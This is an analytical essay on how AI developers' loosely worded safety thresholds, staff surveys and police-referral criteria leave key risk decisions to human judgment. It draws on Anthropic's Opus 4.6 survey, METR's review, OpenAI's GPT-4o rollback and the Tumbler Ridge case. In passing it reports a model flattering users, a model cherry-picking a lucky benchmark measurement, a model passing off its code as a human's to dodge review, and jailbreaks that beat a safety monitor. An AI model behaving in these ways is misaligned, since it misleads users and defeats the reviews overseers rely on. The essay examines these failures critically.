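SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. According to Nolan's summary, major developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and not make misleading statements about whether they comply. Penalties could reach millions of dollars. Anthropic says the act also covers incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The company supported it partly because it leaves developers flexibility in how they carry out safety measures. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill as taking "a very light-touch approach" focused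 on transparency, and as much narrower than the bill the governor vetoed in 2024.

California therefore lets a company choose its own level of acceptable risk and then holds it to what it wrote. This gives companies a reason to write vaguely, since a company that makes exact promises can be caught breaking them. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said the law sets a low floor because a developer can adopt whatever plan it likes and change it as needed. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project complains that companies write the standards that others grade them against. It also reports that companies tend not to keep commitments that conflict with a release. However, the group looks for violations, so its cases can't show how often companies keep their commitments when doing so is against their interests.

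Developers can voluntarily use the European Union's code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the code leads them to explain more of their reasoning. OpenAI wrote a framework to meet both the code and the Californian act, in which it commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might fail. For models covered by the AI Act, it updates its risk report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been materially undermined. At least every six months, it decides whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. If it finds that it hasn't followed the code, it must write a plan to correct this.

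The list of conditions narrows OpenAI's discretion somewhat, because a company that has written "this holds as long as the model can't do X" will find it awkward to ignore evidence that the model can. Otherwise, the two regimes mostly require companies to document their judgment. OpenAI still decides what is acceptable, and its staff still decide first whether an incident is serious enough to report to the authorities.

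### Why developers want room

Developers can fairly say that nobody knows how to write exact thresholds yet. OpenAI's three cyber tests show the difficulty. One uses attack paths that the testers scripted in advance, another covers only web applications, and the simulated networks had no defenders to notice and stop the model. OpenAI says high scores on all three are necessary but not sufficient for High capability. Google DeepMind similarly says its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* argues for adaptable legal standards on the grounds that safety practices are immature.

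An exact threshold in the wrong place can also do worse than judgment, as it did in the reviewer model. Anthropic's first policy, for example, required comprehensive tests every three months. The company found that teams were testing often when they should have been improving their methods, so it extended the interval to six months. The policy also required a sixfold safety buffer between current models and dangerous ones, which Anthropic later admitted its techniques couldn't measure with confidence. Another early threshold, for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help, would have triggered stronger safeguards automatically. Anthropic later decided that models at that level didn't need them, and changed the threshold to trigger further testing instead.

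These changes may all have been good corrections, but they also all gave the company more freedom, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a threshold was wrong or had become inconvenient.

Immature measurement explains only some of the vagueness. Without any new science, a company could name the person who can block a release and promise that an outsider will see the evidence. It could also say in advance what it will do if the tests are inconclusive. OpenAI did roughly this for GPT-5.3-Codex's cyber rating, reaching a clear decision from three imperfect tests and a cautious assumption. It could have made the same assumption about autonomy. A related objection, raised in the commentary on OpenAI's 2025 framework, is that the company promises safeguards but generally doesn't say how sure it must be that they work. "Sufficiently minimize" could mean 90% confidence or 99%, and a developer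 could choose a figure even if its estimates were rough.

### What reaches the committee

Under the written frameworks, committees and executives make these decisions, and the engineer reading logs at night has no part in them. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation". The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the risk report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models.

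But the committees depend on what other people send them. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group receives a report with test results and "any noteworthy observations" that affect how to interpret the results. "Noteworthy" is no clearer than "significant", so somebody has to decide which observations qualify.

OpenAI's account of GPT-5.3-Codex describes several decisions that relied on judgment. An in-house cybersecurity expert sorted the hacking challenges by difficulty. Staff ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in another test because of technical problems. Red-teamers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, tricks that reliably defeat a safeguard across many requests. They found six that worked completely against an automated monitor, and OpenAI judged these "not blocking", meaning they need not delay the launch. This may well have been right, since the monitor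 was only one of several safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group found the safeguards sufficient overall, but OpenAI doesn't say who first decided that the six jailbreaks could wait.

The same monitor also passes work to human reviewers. In a deliberately difficult test, only 24% of the model responses it flagged belonged to the categories it was looking for. OpenAI warns that false alarms could delay the detection of real attackers, and that experts may disagree about borderline cases even after training. These are the two problems the reviewer model predicted, that true alarms would be rare and that reviewers would have different thresholds.

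Staff who see something wrong have official channels. Any OpenAI employee can raise a concern about a possible breach of the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's arrangements are more detailed. Its staff can make informal inquiries, report anonymously and choose who receives their report. The company promises to protect them from retaliation, and the board receives quarterly updates on the reports. In Diekmann's game, such arrangements lower the burden of speaking up, so we would expect more people to do it. However, these channels are mainly for breaches of company policy, and the engineer's log entry may not have involved one.

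The relevant document at OpenAI for an entry like hers would be its incident response plan. OpenAI says the plan's definitions are "optimized for operational decision-making", but the published framework gives only an outline. Staff may therefore have much more exact instructions than "as appropriate" suggests, or they may have exact instructions that nobody follows, as some of the petrochemical workers did. The frameworks also can't show whether OpenAI's leaders have ever rejected the Safety Advisory Group's advice, or how often employees keep a worry to themselves.

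Companies occasionally publish accounts of how they have applied their own frameworks. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and found a few lapses, all of which it judged to pose minimal risk. One set of tests had finished three days late, partly because the policy defined the testing interval ambiguously. Staff had also replaced some of the tests the policy specified, although on one reading the policy required Anthropic to amend it first. A company reviewing itself may miss larger failures or judge them leniently, but these lapses show that its staff were working with unclear rules.

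Companies can also do more than their frameworks require. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research then in force. Crossing it would have required the company to analyse the risks from misaligned models. Anthropic said that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and needed assessments "more subjective than we would like", which had come to include a survey of its own staff. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

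## Staff surveys and testers' opinions as grounds for releasing a model

Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 had 16 respondents. The company had to decide whether the model could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", its policy's threshold for automated AI research at the time. It had built automated tests for this, but Opus 4.6 scored too high on most of them for the results to rule out that it had reached the threshold.

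These tests could clear a model, because a low score would show that it lacked a skill any researcher needs, but a high score left the question open. In one test, the model had to speed up a low-level program. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make the program 300 times faster. Opus 4.6 made it 427 times faster with an experimental scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks) and 190 times faster with the standard one. It scored 0.613 on a set of small research tasks, where a score below 0.6 would have cleared it. The designer of those tasks had chosen 0.6 by judgment, so the limit was also partly an opinion.

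A few results still counted against the model. For example, it passed only 66% of the harder checks in a compiler-writing task, below the bar of 90%. But Anthropic decided that most of its automated tests no longer gave useful evidence and relied mainly on the survey.

### Counting sixteen answers

Anthropic asked members of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 was more likely than not to become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

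Anthropic then contacted the five who had not said "unlikely". It had some reason to, because several of them had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with a yes, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, each of the five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection. The company reported the final result as 0 of 16.

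If that explanation is right, up to five of the sixteen misread a question about their own employer's policy. Nobody seems to have checked whether any of the other eleven misread it in the opposite direction, for example by picturing a more senior researcher. Following up only the worrying answers can't increase their number. In the terms of a noise audit, 55 of the 120 pairs of respondents (46%) disagreed at first, although some of that disagreement may reflect real differences between their jobs.

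One of the five never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up. Yet Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a broader assessment published the same month, states, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." In fact, fifteen participants answered "unlikely" and one gave no direct answer. This small mistake, like the selective follow-up, made the model look safer.

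Anthropic had not decided in advance how many yes answers would be too many. It said only that it would expect "many affirmative responses", across most or all parts of the company, for a model that had crossed the threshold. An internal team critiqued the evidence, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive made the final decision. Those two could have judged that five yes answers did not count as "many", even if all five people had stood by their first answers.

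To its credit, Anthropic published the original split, called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model", and deliberately surveyed ordinary users as well as enthusiasts. Whether the model had crossed the threshold also mattered less than it might seem, because the model already had the security that crossing it would have required. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* also supplied the required analysis of misalignment risks, so that compliance would not depend on "difficult and subjective assessments" of capability. This precaution probably did more for safety than surveying another ten people would have.

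The *Risk Report* relied more on the survey. In it, Anthropic said there was a "very low" risk that Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would cause a catastrophe by automating research, citing the model's limited capabilities.

### What METR found

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed this part of the *Risk Report* at Anthropic's invitation and saw the survey questions. It agreed with the conclusion but judged the evidence inadequate. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest answer respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". METR considered this a significant flaw because that answer could mean anything from 0% to almost 50%.

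The wording could also have steered respondents. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, the stricter safety level associated with the threshold, and its first line told staff that their answers were a main input on "ruling out or in" that level. The table with the most important question described capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so respondents learned what their employer expected before they answered. METR rated the framing, the follow-up messages and the small sample as minor issues. It had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but found no reason in them to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

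METR also doubted that staff can judge how AI affects their own work. In a randomised trial it ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had actually made them 19% slower. Models have improved a great deal since then, but people have not necessarily become better at estimating the effect. METR was especially sceptical when respondents who had spent little time with a model guessed what it could do with better tools.

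The survey also asked about the wrong level of capability. Suppose AI did all the programming, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, while humans chose the research direction. Progress might become much faster and bring most of the dangers Anthropic was worried about, yet every respondent could still truthfully say that the model couldn't replace a researcher. METR also wanted an argument for Anthropic's assumption that AI would automate AI research before other dangerous kinds of research.

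METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field. Without this evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. But Anthropic could not have had the evidence from public use when it released the model. METR's agreement is therefore good evidence that Anthropic reached the right answer, but not that it had adequate grounds at the time.

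The review was not fully independent, because Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic did not veto it or remove anything, but METR wants future agreements to allow the company only to redact sensitive details.

### Why sixteen answers of "below 50%" are not enough

If all sixteen respondents had thought there was a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, they would all have chosen "unlikely". They would have chosen the same answer if they had all thought the chance was 1%. The survey therefore can't distinguish between these two cases, and surveying 1,600 people wouldn't have changed that.

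The sixteen reassuring answers from staff were all about the same model, so if the model could do the job, all sixteen were wrong. Their probabilities therefore can't be multiplied as if the answers were independent. Multiplying 50% by itself sixteen times gives about 1 in 65,000, which is the chance of sixteen independent coin tosses all landing heads.

A larger sample would help answer a different question, which is how many of Anthropic's technical staff would say yes. Even if Anthropic had picked the sixteen people at random and all of them had said no from the start, as many as 17% of the staff could still have been on the yes side. (If 17% were, sixteen random people would all say no about 5% of the time, the usual cut-off.) With five yes answers out of sixteen, the corresponding range is roughly 11% to 59%.

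How unlikely the capability has to be depends on what would follow from it:

risk of catastrophe = chance that the model has the capability × chance of catastrophe if it does.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model with the capability has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe, and that "very low" means a risk below 1 in 1,000. The chance that the model has the capability would then have to be below 10%. An answer of "below 50%" allows a risk of up to 1 in 200, five times the limit. Anthropic could have argued that catastrophe would be very unlikely even if the model had the capability, but its stated reason was that the model didn't have it.

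METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people write any percentage. It also recommended more respondents, neutral wording and a description of how long each person had used the model. A finer scale would show whether staff meant 40% or 1%, but people may not be able to reliably distinguish 1% from 5% for something that has never happened. That is presumably why METR also suggested tracking other evidence, such as the efficiency of AI algorithms and spending on AI research.

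### What later releases relied on

Anthropic surveyed 18 people about its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, as had happened before. Reporting the unrevised answers was an improvement, but Anthropic still discounted the worrying ones, this time without asking the respondents what they meant.

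For Mythos Preview, 28% of answers were worrying, compared with 31% of the first answers about Opus 4.6, even though Mythos Preview was clearly stronger in Anthropic's other tests. The respondents or the exact question may have changed, but a survey of so few people could also easily miss a large real difference between two models.

By then Anthropic had replaced the old threshold with the one about doubling the speed of AI progress, and the survey was no longer its main evidence. It based its finding mainly on the Responsible Scaling Officer's qualitative judgment that the model did not "seem close" to replacing its researchers and engineers, especially senior ones. The officer had talked to employees and watched how they worked. Anthropic conceded that the basis for this judgment was hard to show to others, and that it was less confident than for any earlier model. When a single person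 makes the judgment, a company can't measure disagreement as it can with sixteen people.

Anthropic published examples of Mythos Preview's failures. In one, the model was supposed to speed up a program. It ran about 160 extra experiments, most of which repeated identical code to get a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as its new best result. Outsiders can learn more from such an example than from a percentage, because they can see what went wrong and judge whether a human researcher would do the same. But Anthropic chose the examples to illustrate the model's limits, so they can't show how often it worked well. One external tester found that Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five main insights in an unpublished research task, compared with two for Opus 4.6.

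Anthropic also introduced a numerical measure. It combined results from hundreds of benchmarks into one capability score and compared the score's recent rate of increase with its earlier rate. The recent rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where Anthropic divided the period. On its face, this could mean that the pace of progress had doubled. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains to advances by human researchers. It described the interviews as its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was least able to back up in public. Its interpretation of the new measure therefore still depended on what staff said.

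A survey about productivity needed as much interpretation. Staff estimated, on average, that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as working without AI. Anthropic calculated that this less than doubled the pace of overall progress, because research also needs computing power, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. If progress grows as productivity raised to a fixed exponent, these figures imply an exponent of about 0.19 and progress about 1.3 times as fast as without AI. The finding depends at least as much on this exponent as on the staff's answers, since with an exponent of 0.5 the same answers would mean that progress had already doubled.

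Anthropic also looked into several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution by itself. The contributions were real but smaller than first thought. The company admitted that checking only positive claims introduces some selection bias. The same bias applies to its follow-up of the five respondents in February.

For several later models, Anthropic relied on comparison with models it had already assessed. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Anthropic treated Opus 4.7 as roughly equivalent to Opus 4.6 in autonomy, and that the extended staff survey in the Opus 4.7 system card was about Mythos Preview. In May, Anthropic (2026) judged that Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond Mythos Preview. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reported that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. Comparison is a sensible way to avoid repeating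 work, but if Anthropic misjudged the stronger model, the mistake carries over to every model compared with it.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June, are two versions of one model. They were Anthropic's most capable at the time, so Anthropic could not justify their release by comparing them with an earlier model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair has headings for examples of the model's mistakes, the capability trend, internal measures of acceleration and external testing, but none for a staff survey. One heading describes the model trying to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. Anthropic concluded that the model was well below its human engineers and in line with the expected trend, and METR's tests were consistent with this. METR had recommended a larger sample and a finer scale for the survey, but Anthropic seems instead to have stopped using it as central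 evidence.

The margin has kept shrinking. In its August report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document, reports that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction. For the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again rated the risk as low and judged the model to be well below the level of its researchers and engineers.

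### When testers had doubts and the numbers looked good

OpenAI had the opposite problem in April 2025, when it was about to update GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Its measurements were reassuring, but some of its testers had concerns. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

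In its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company thought the new signal had weakened the one that kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, its automated evaluations looked good, and so did its A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.

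OpenAI also has experts talk to each new model before release, in what it informally calls "vibe checks". Some experts reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI released the model despite these impressions because the numbers were favourable, and later called this the wrong decision.

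OpenAI's testers voiced their doubts, so the failure came afterwards, when those with authority decided how much weight to give those doubts. The Thiokol engineers who advised against the Challenger launch had some data, though it was thin, whereas OpenAI's testers had only an impression. OpenAI's decision-makers had no agreed rule for how much an unexplained worry should count against good results.

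Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try models early and add sycophancy to its release tests. In August 2025 it published sycophancy scores for GPT-5, whose main version scored a little over a third of GPT-4o's score. The testers' vague impression had led to a repeatable test, but only after the bad release.

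The episode supports the objection to METR's criticism that experts sometimes notice problems that tests miss. Anthropic similarly defended its survey by arguing that the experience of people doing real research could be a more accurate guide than a fixed set of tasks. Both companies have a point, but an impression that something is wrong is usually stronger evidence than not noticing a problem.

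Suppose that a model has a 20% chance of having a fault, and that each tester has a 10% chance of noticing a real fault and a 1% chance of reporting one that isn't there. If one tester reports a fault, the chance that there is one rises to 71%. If fifteen colleagues have looked independently and noticed nothing, the same report still leaves the chance at 37%. If all sixteen notice nothing, the chance falls to about 5%. That is useful reassurance, but 5% is hardly a "very low" chance of something catastrophic, and the reassurance would be weaker if the testers had all used the model in similar ways.

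A few testers' doubts can be reason enough to delay a release, but the absence of doubts among staff can be a poor main reason to approve one. How much weight to give testers' doubts depends on how often they are false alarms. If testers feel that something is off about every new model, a company that always waits for them will delay many harmless releases. The GPT-4o testers are well known because they turned out to be right, but OpenAI did not publish figures on how often such doubts had proved unfounded.

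### Whether graders agree on a written policy

OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. A company can test whether a model follows such a rule by having people or other AI models grade many of its answers. But the result means little if the graders interpret the rule differently, so researchers measure how well they agree.

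The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases in which two graders give the same verdict. It can be misleading when violations are rare. Suppose that each of two graders marks 10% of answers as violations. If they did this at random, they would still agree on 82% of the answers, because both would accept most of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

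If the graders agree on 90% of answers, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In 1,000 answers, each of these graders would mark 100 violations, but they would have only 50 of those in common. Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to three or more graders by averaging over all pairs.

In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used disagreement between models to look for ambiguities and contradictions in published specifications. They generated scenarios in which a model had to choose between two legitimate values, and gave them to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models' responses differed substantially in more than 70,000 scenarios. Differences between companies' models don't show that any one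 specification is unclear, since each company has its own. The results for OpenAI's models are stronger evidence, because when those models disagreed strongly with each other, they were also 5 to 13 times as likely to violate OpenAI's specification frequently.

The researchers then had three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, grade whether responses complied with OpenAI's specification. The models' agreement was moderate by the usual convention, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.42. If half the responses had been violations, this would mean that two graders agreed 71% of the time. Some disagreements arose because the graders interpreted the same principles differently. But the scenarios were deliberately difficult, so graders would probably agree more often on ordinary conversations. Human reviewers with training and colleagues to consult might do better or worse than these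 models.

Even a single grader may not apply a policy consistently. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested models that developers and researchers commonly use to judge whether an output is harmful. Small changes, such as to the output's style, raised the share of harmful outputs that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. This is a kind of pattern noise, since style should not affect whether the content is harmful. A company that replaced its staff's impressions with an automated grader would get a more precise number, but it would still have to check the grader against cases with known answers.

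## When account reviewers had to decide whether to call the police

Account reviewers at AI companies apply written policies, and occasionally they have to judge whether a user is about to hurt somebody. In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had described scenarios involving gun violence. Staff reviewed the account, and OpenAI banned it but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the same user, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, and then herself.

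OpenAI gave its account about two weeks later in a letter to Canada's AI minister. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policies and whether to refer the case to the police. OpenAI found a breach of policy but no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. After the attacker's name became public, the company discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

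The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, adds that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated what to do. Some thought the user might commit real violence and urged the company's leaders to contact the Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it.

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI in April, and 30 people who were present at the shooting, including students and teachers, filed complaints in September. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports their main new allegation, that OpenAI's investigators judged the chats a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police, but the global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics, overruled them. One complaint alleges that the decision came from the head of that team,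 Chris Lehane, or somebody under him, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, ratified it. It makes both claims "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things their clients believe but do not know first-hand.

OpenAI denies this. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the decision or that the investigators reported to him. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to Kwon himself, and that political and public relations considerations play no part.

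### Whose judgment settled it

The accounts disagree on the most important point here, which is who decided not to alert the authorities. Fortune (2026), summarising the Wall Street Journal's story, wrote that the dozen staff members made the decision themselves. If so, the case is a larger version of the engineer's, because a group of employees used their own reading of a vague threshold to decide what to do about a worrying record.

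The Wall Street Journal's own article says that leaders made the decision, and The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises it the same way. In this account, the employees noticed the danger, said so, and passed the question up, which the engineer had failed to do. A different opinion among the reviewers would not have changed the outcome, since some of them already wanted to call the police. The helicopter pilots in Iraq had a similar experience when they complained about fighters locking radar onto them.

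Kwon's statement is compatible with this second version. He denied that a particular executive was involved or that public relations played a part, but in the passages Bond quotes he did not say who made the decision or whether the investigators had recommended a referral. Leaders may also have had a better reason than protecting the company's image. According to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a short summary of another Wall Street Journal report, staff at one meeting pushed for more referrals while the legal team argued for users' privacy.

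So the case supports only part of the idea that vague rules leave risk decisions to individuals. "Credible and imminent" left a lot open to interpretation, but the decision lay with whoever had the final say, probably somebody senior. A more exact rule would have limited the leaders too. If the policy had required a referral whenever a user described a plan to attack a particular place, and this user had done so, an executive who didn't want to make a referral would have had to break the rule instead of interpreting it.

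Individual reviewers still had discretion earlier in the process. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that trained staff look at each flagged conversation in context and can dismiss it, act against the account or send it for closer review. Only a limited number of cases reach an in-depth investigation, where staff assess the risk using "structured criteria". A reviewer who dismisses a flag settles the matter alone, without a debate that a newspaper could later report. The Tumbler Ridge case was sent on for closer review, so it is a poor guide to how reviewers make those first decisions.

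### What "imminent" could have meant

OpenAI has described its threshold in three slightly different ways. Its spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that a referral required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary wrote of credible and imminent *planning*, which is narrower, because someone can be dangerous without typing out a plan. The April post refers to an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", without "serious" or "physical". These may be loose summaries of one internal document. But if the reviewers' instructions varied like this, two careful people could have reached opposite conclusions about the same chats.

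The word "imminent" probably mattered most. Nearly eight months passed between the ban and the shooting. If "imminent" means within days, the risk in June 2025 may not have been imminent, and OpenAI may have applied its threshold correctly. The fault would then be where the company had set the threshold, and clearer wording alone would have led to the same decision with less argument. A reviewer who looked for a plan with a set time, as the British helpline staff typically did, might not have found one.

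Outsiders can't tell, because they haven't seen the chats. British Columbia's attorney general says OpenAI refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). Court cases may eventually make more of it public. The province's premier complains that OpenAI walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026), but a private settlement might have kept the evidence private too.

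British Columbia has also sued, asserting that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). That is possible but hard to establish. Local police had already visited the user's home several times over her mental health and had temporarily removed guns from it. A call from OpenAI might have told officers something important, or it might have added little to what they already knew, which had not led them to prevent the attack.

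The case shows that OpenAI had relevant information about a dangerous person but that she didn't meet its threshold for calling the police. If the Wall Street Journal's sources are right, some staff recognised the danger. The case can't show how good the threshold was overall, because nobody outside the company knows how many equally alarming accounts belonged to people who never hurt anybody.

### Lower thresholds and looser ones

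OpenAI had already changed its criteria when it wrote to the minister. O'Leary said the company had made them "more flexible", because a user may be about to commit violence without discussing the target, means and timing in a chat. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. OpenAI also promised a direct point of contact for the Canadian police, which should make referrals quicker once someone has decided to make one.

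The change requires less evidence and also leaves more to the reviewer's judgment, though a company could do either without the other. An invented example shows the difference. Suppose that 60% of dangerous users mention a target, 70% a means and 30% a time, and that each mention is independent of the others. Among harmless users whose accounts get flagged, such as novelists and people venting, the figures are 20%, 30% and 5%.

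| Rule | Dangerous users referred | Harmless flagged users referred |
|---|---|---|
| Refer if all three are present | 13% | 0.3% |
| Refer if any two are present | 56% | 7.9% |

Requiring two elements instead of three catches over four times as many dangerous users, but it also gets far more harmless users reported to the police. Both rules are exact, so reviewers who apply the same rule and agree on what a chat contains will make the same decision, and an auditor could check it afterwards.

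Flexible criteria can catch dangerous users whom both rules miss. In the example, 8% of dangerous users mention none of the three elements, but an expert might still notice that one of them has become fixated on past attacks over several weeks. OpenAI says in its April post that some risks become clear only from a pattern across a long conversation or several conversations. No short list of elements would capture all such patterns, so there is a case for using judgment.

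With flexible criteria, however, two experts may see different patterns in the same chats, and outsiders have no fixed rule to check a decision against. Flexible criteria also don't solve the problem alleged in the lawsuits. An executive who wanted to overrule the investigators could still say that the risk was not "imminent and credible", since OpenAI has kept those words. A company could solve this problem without defining the words any better, for instance by letting investigators refer a case to the police on their own authority, or by requiring anyone who overrules them to sign a written reason.

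O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account if it discovered it today. This offers limited reassurance, because everybody at OpenAI now knows what the user did. OpenAI could test the claim more fairly with something like a noise audit. It could remove the identifying details from the June 2025 chats, mix them with equally worrying chats from users who harmed nobody, and give the set to reviewers who did not know the case. If eight out of ten reviewers referred the account, the claim would be convincing, but the number of other accounts they referred would matter just as much.

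In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary said the work with experts took place "several months" earlier, so OpenAI may well have loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police before the shooting. She wrote that the company would refer the account if it were discovered today, which suggests that nobody had gone back to accounts banned under the old criteria. A company that lowers a threshold could recheck the cases that fell just short of the old one. There would be a limited number of them, since OpenAI has already banned these users and somebody has already read their chats.

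### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI announced on 30 October that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, which is more than two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI did not disclose figures for any earlier quarter, the number of conversations it had reviewed, the countries involved or how many referrals led to an arrest.

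The Wall Street Journal report that Inshorts summarises put OpenAI's usual number of referrals at 15 to 30 a year. At its third-quarter pace, the company would make about 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times as many. The two figures may not measure the same thing, and ChatGPT's users and OpenAI's detection systems may also have changed. Still, the increase is so large that the company probably lowered its threshold in practice.

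It also fits the prediction that thresholds move towards caution when misses are visible and false alarms do little harm to whoever decides. Since February, OpenAI has faced dozens of lawsuits and angry ministers, and Altman has apologised publicly, all because of one referral the company did not make. When it makes an unnecessary referral, the user and the police bear most of the burden.

More referrals are not necessarily better ones. OpenAI says its referrals are disrupting violent plots, and links to two news reports as support. One is about a Brazilian farmer whom the authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his young son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it on to Brazil. The man was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues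 that OpenAI handed over the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies.

This may have saved a child's life or put an innocent man in jail for nearly two months. It is also weak support for the claim about the third quarter, because the arrest, 54 days before 13 August, was around 20 June, before that quarter began. The missing replies matter whether or not the man was innocent. OpenAI tells its own reviewers to read a flagged message with the surrounding conversation, and if the lawyer is right, the investigators in Brazil could not do so.

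OpenAI has promised more information in a Community Safety Report every six months. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that the first is due in early 2027, and according to Rijo it will cover the second half of 2026. The company says the reports will include "relevant data" but has not committed to publishing any particular figure. The most useful figures would be how many cases staff reviewed in depth, how many they referred, how often the police found a credible danger, and how often someone senior to the investigators reversed their recommendation. The number of reversals would also help show whether what is alleged about Tumbler Ridge happens regularly.

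### Anthropic's referrals

Anthropic has said less about its criteria. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's privacy policy allows it to share personal data with the police if it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property. This test is broader than OpenAI's because it covers property and does not mention imminence. Anthropic's policy also permits disclosure but does not require it, whereas OpenAI states that it notifies the police when its threshold is met.

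Three of Anthropic's referrals have become public. In August a user in San Francisco claimed to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. He later told a newspaper that he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested him. In September a woman in Florida told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that she would attack a sheriff's office, and a day later she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's monitoring flagged the messages, human reviewers reported them, and deputies arrested her. The sheriff said she had described using AI like a diary. She faced a felony charge under a Florida law on written threats of mass shootings or terrorism.

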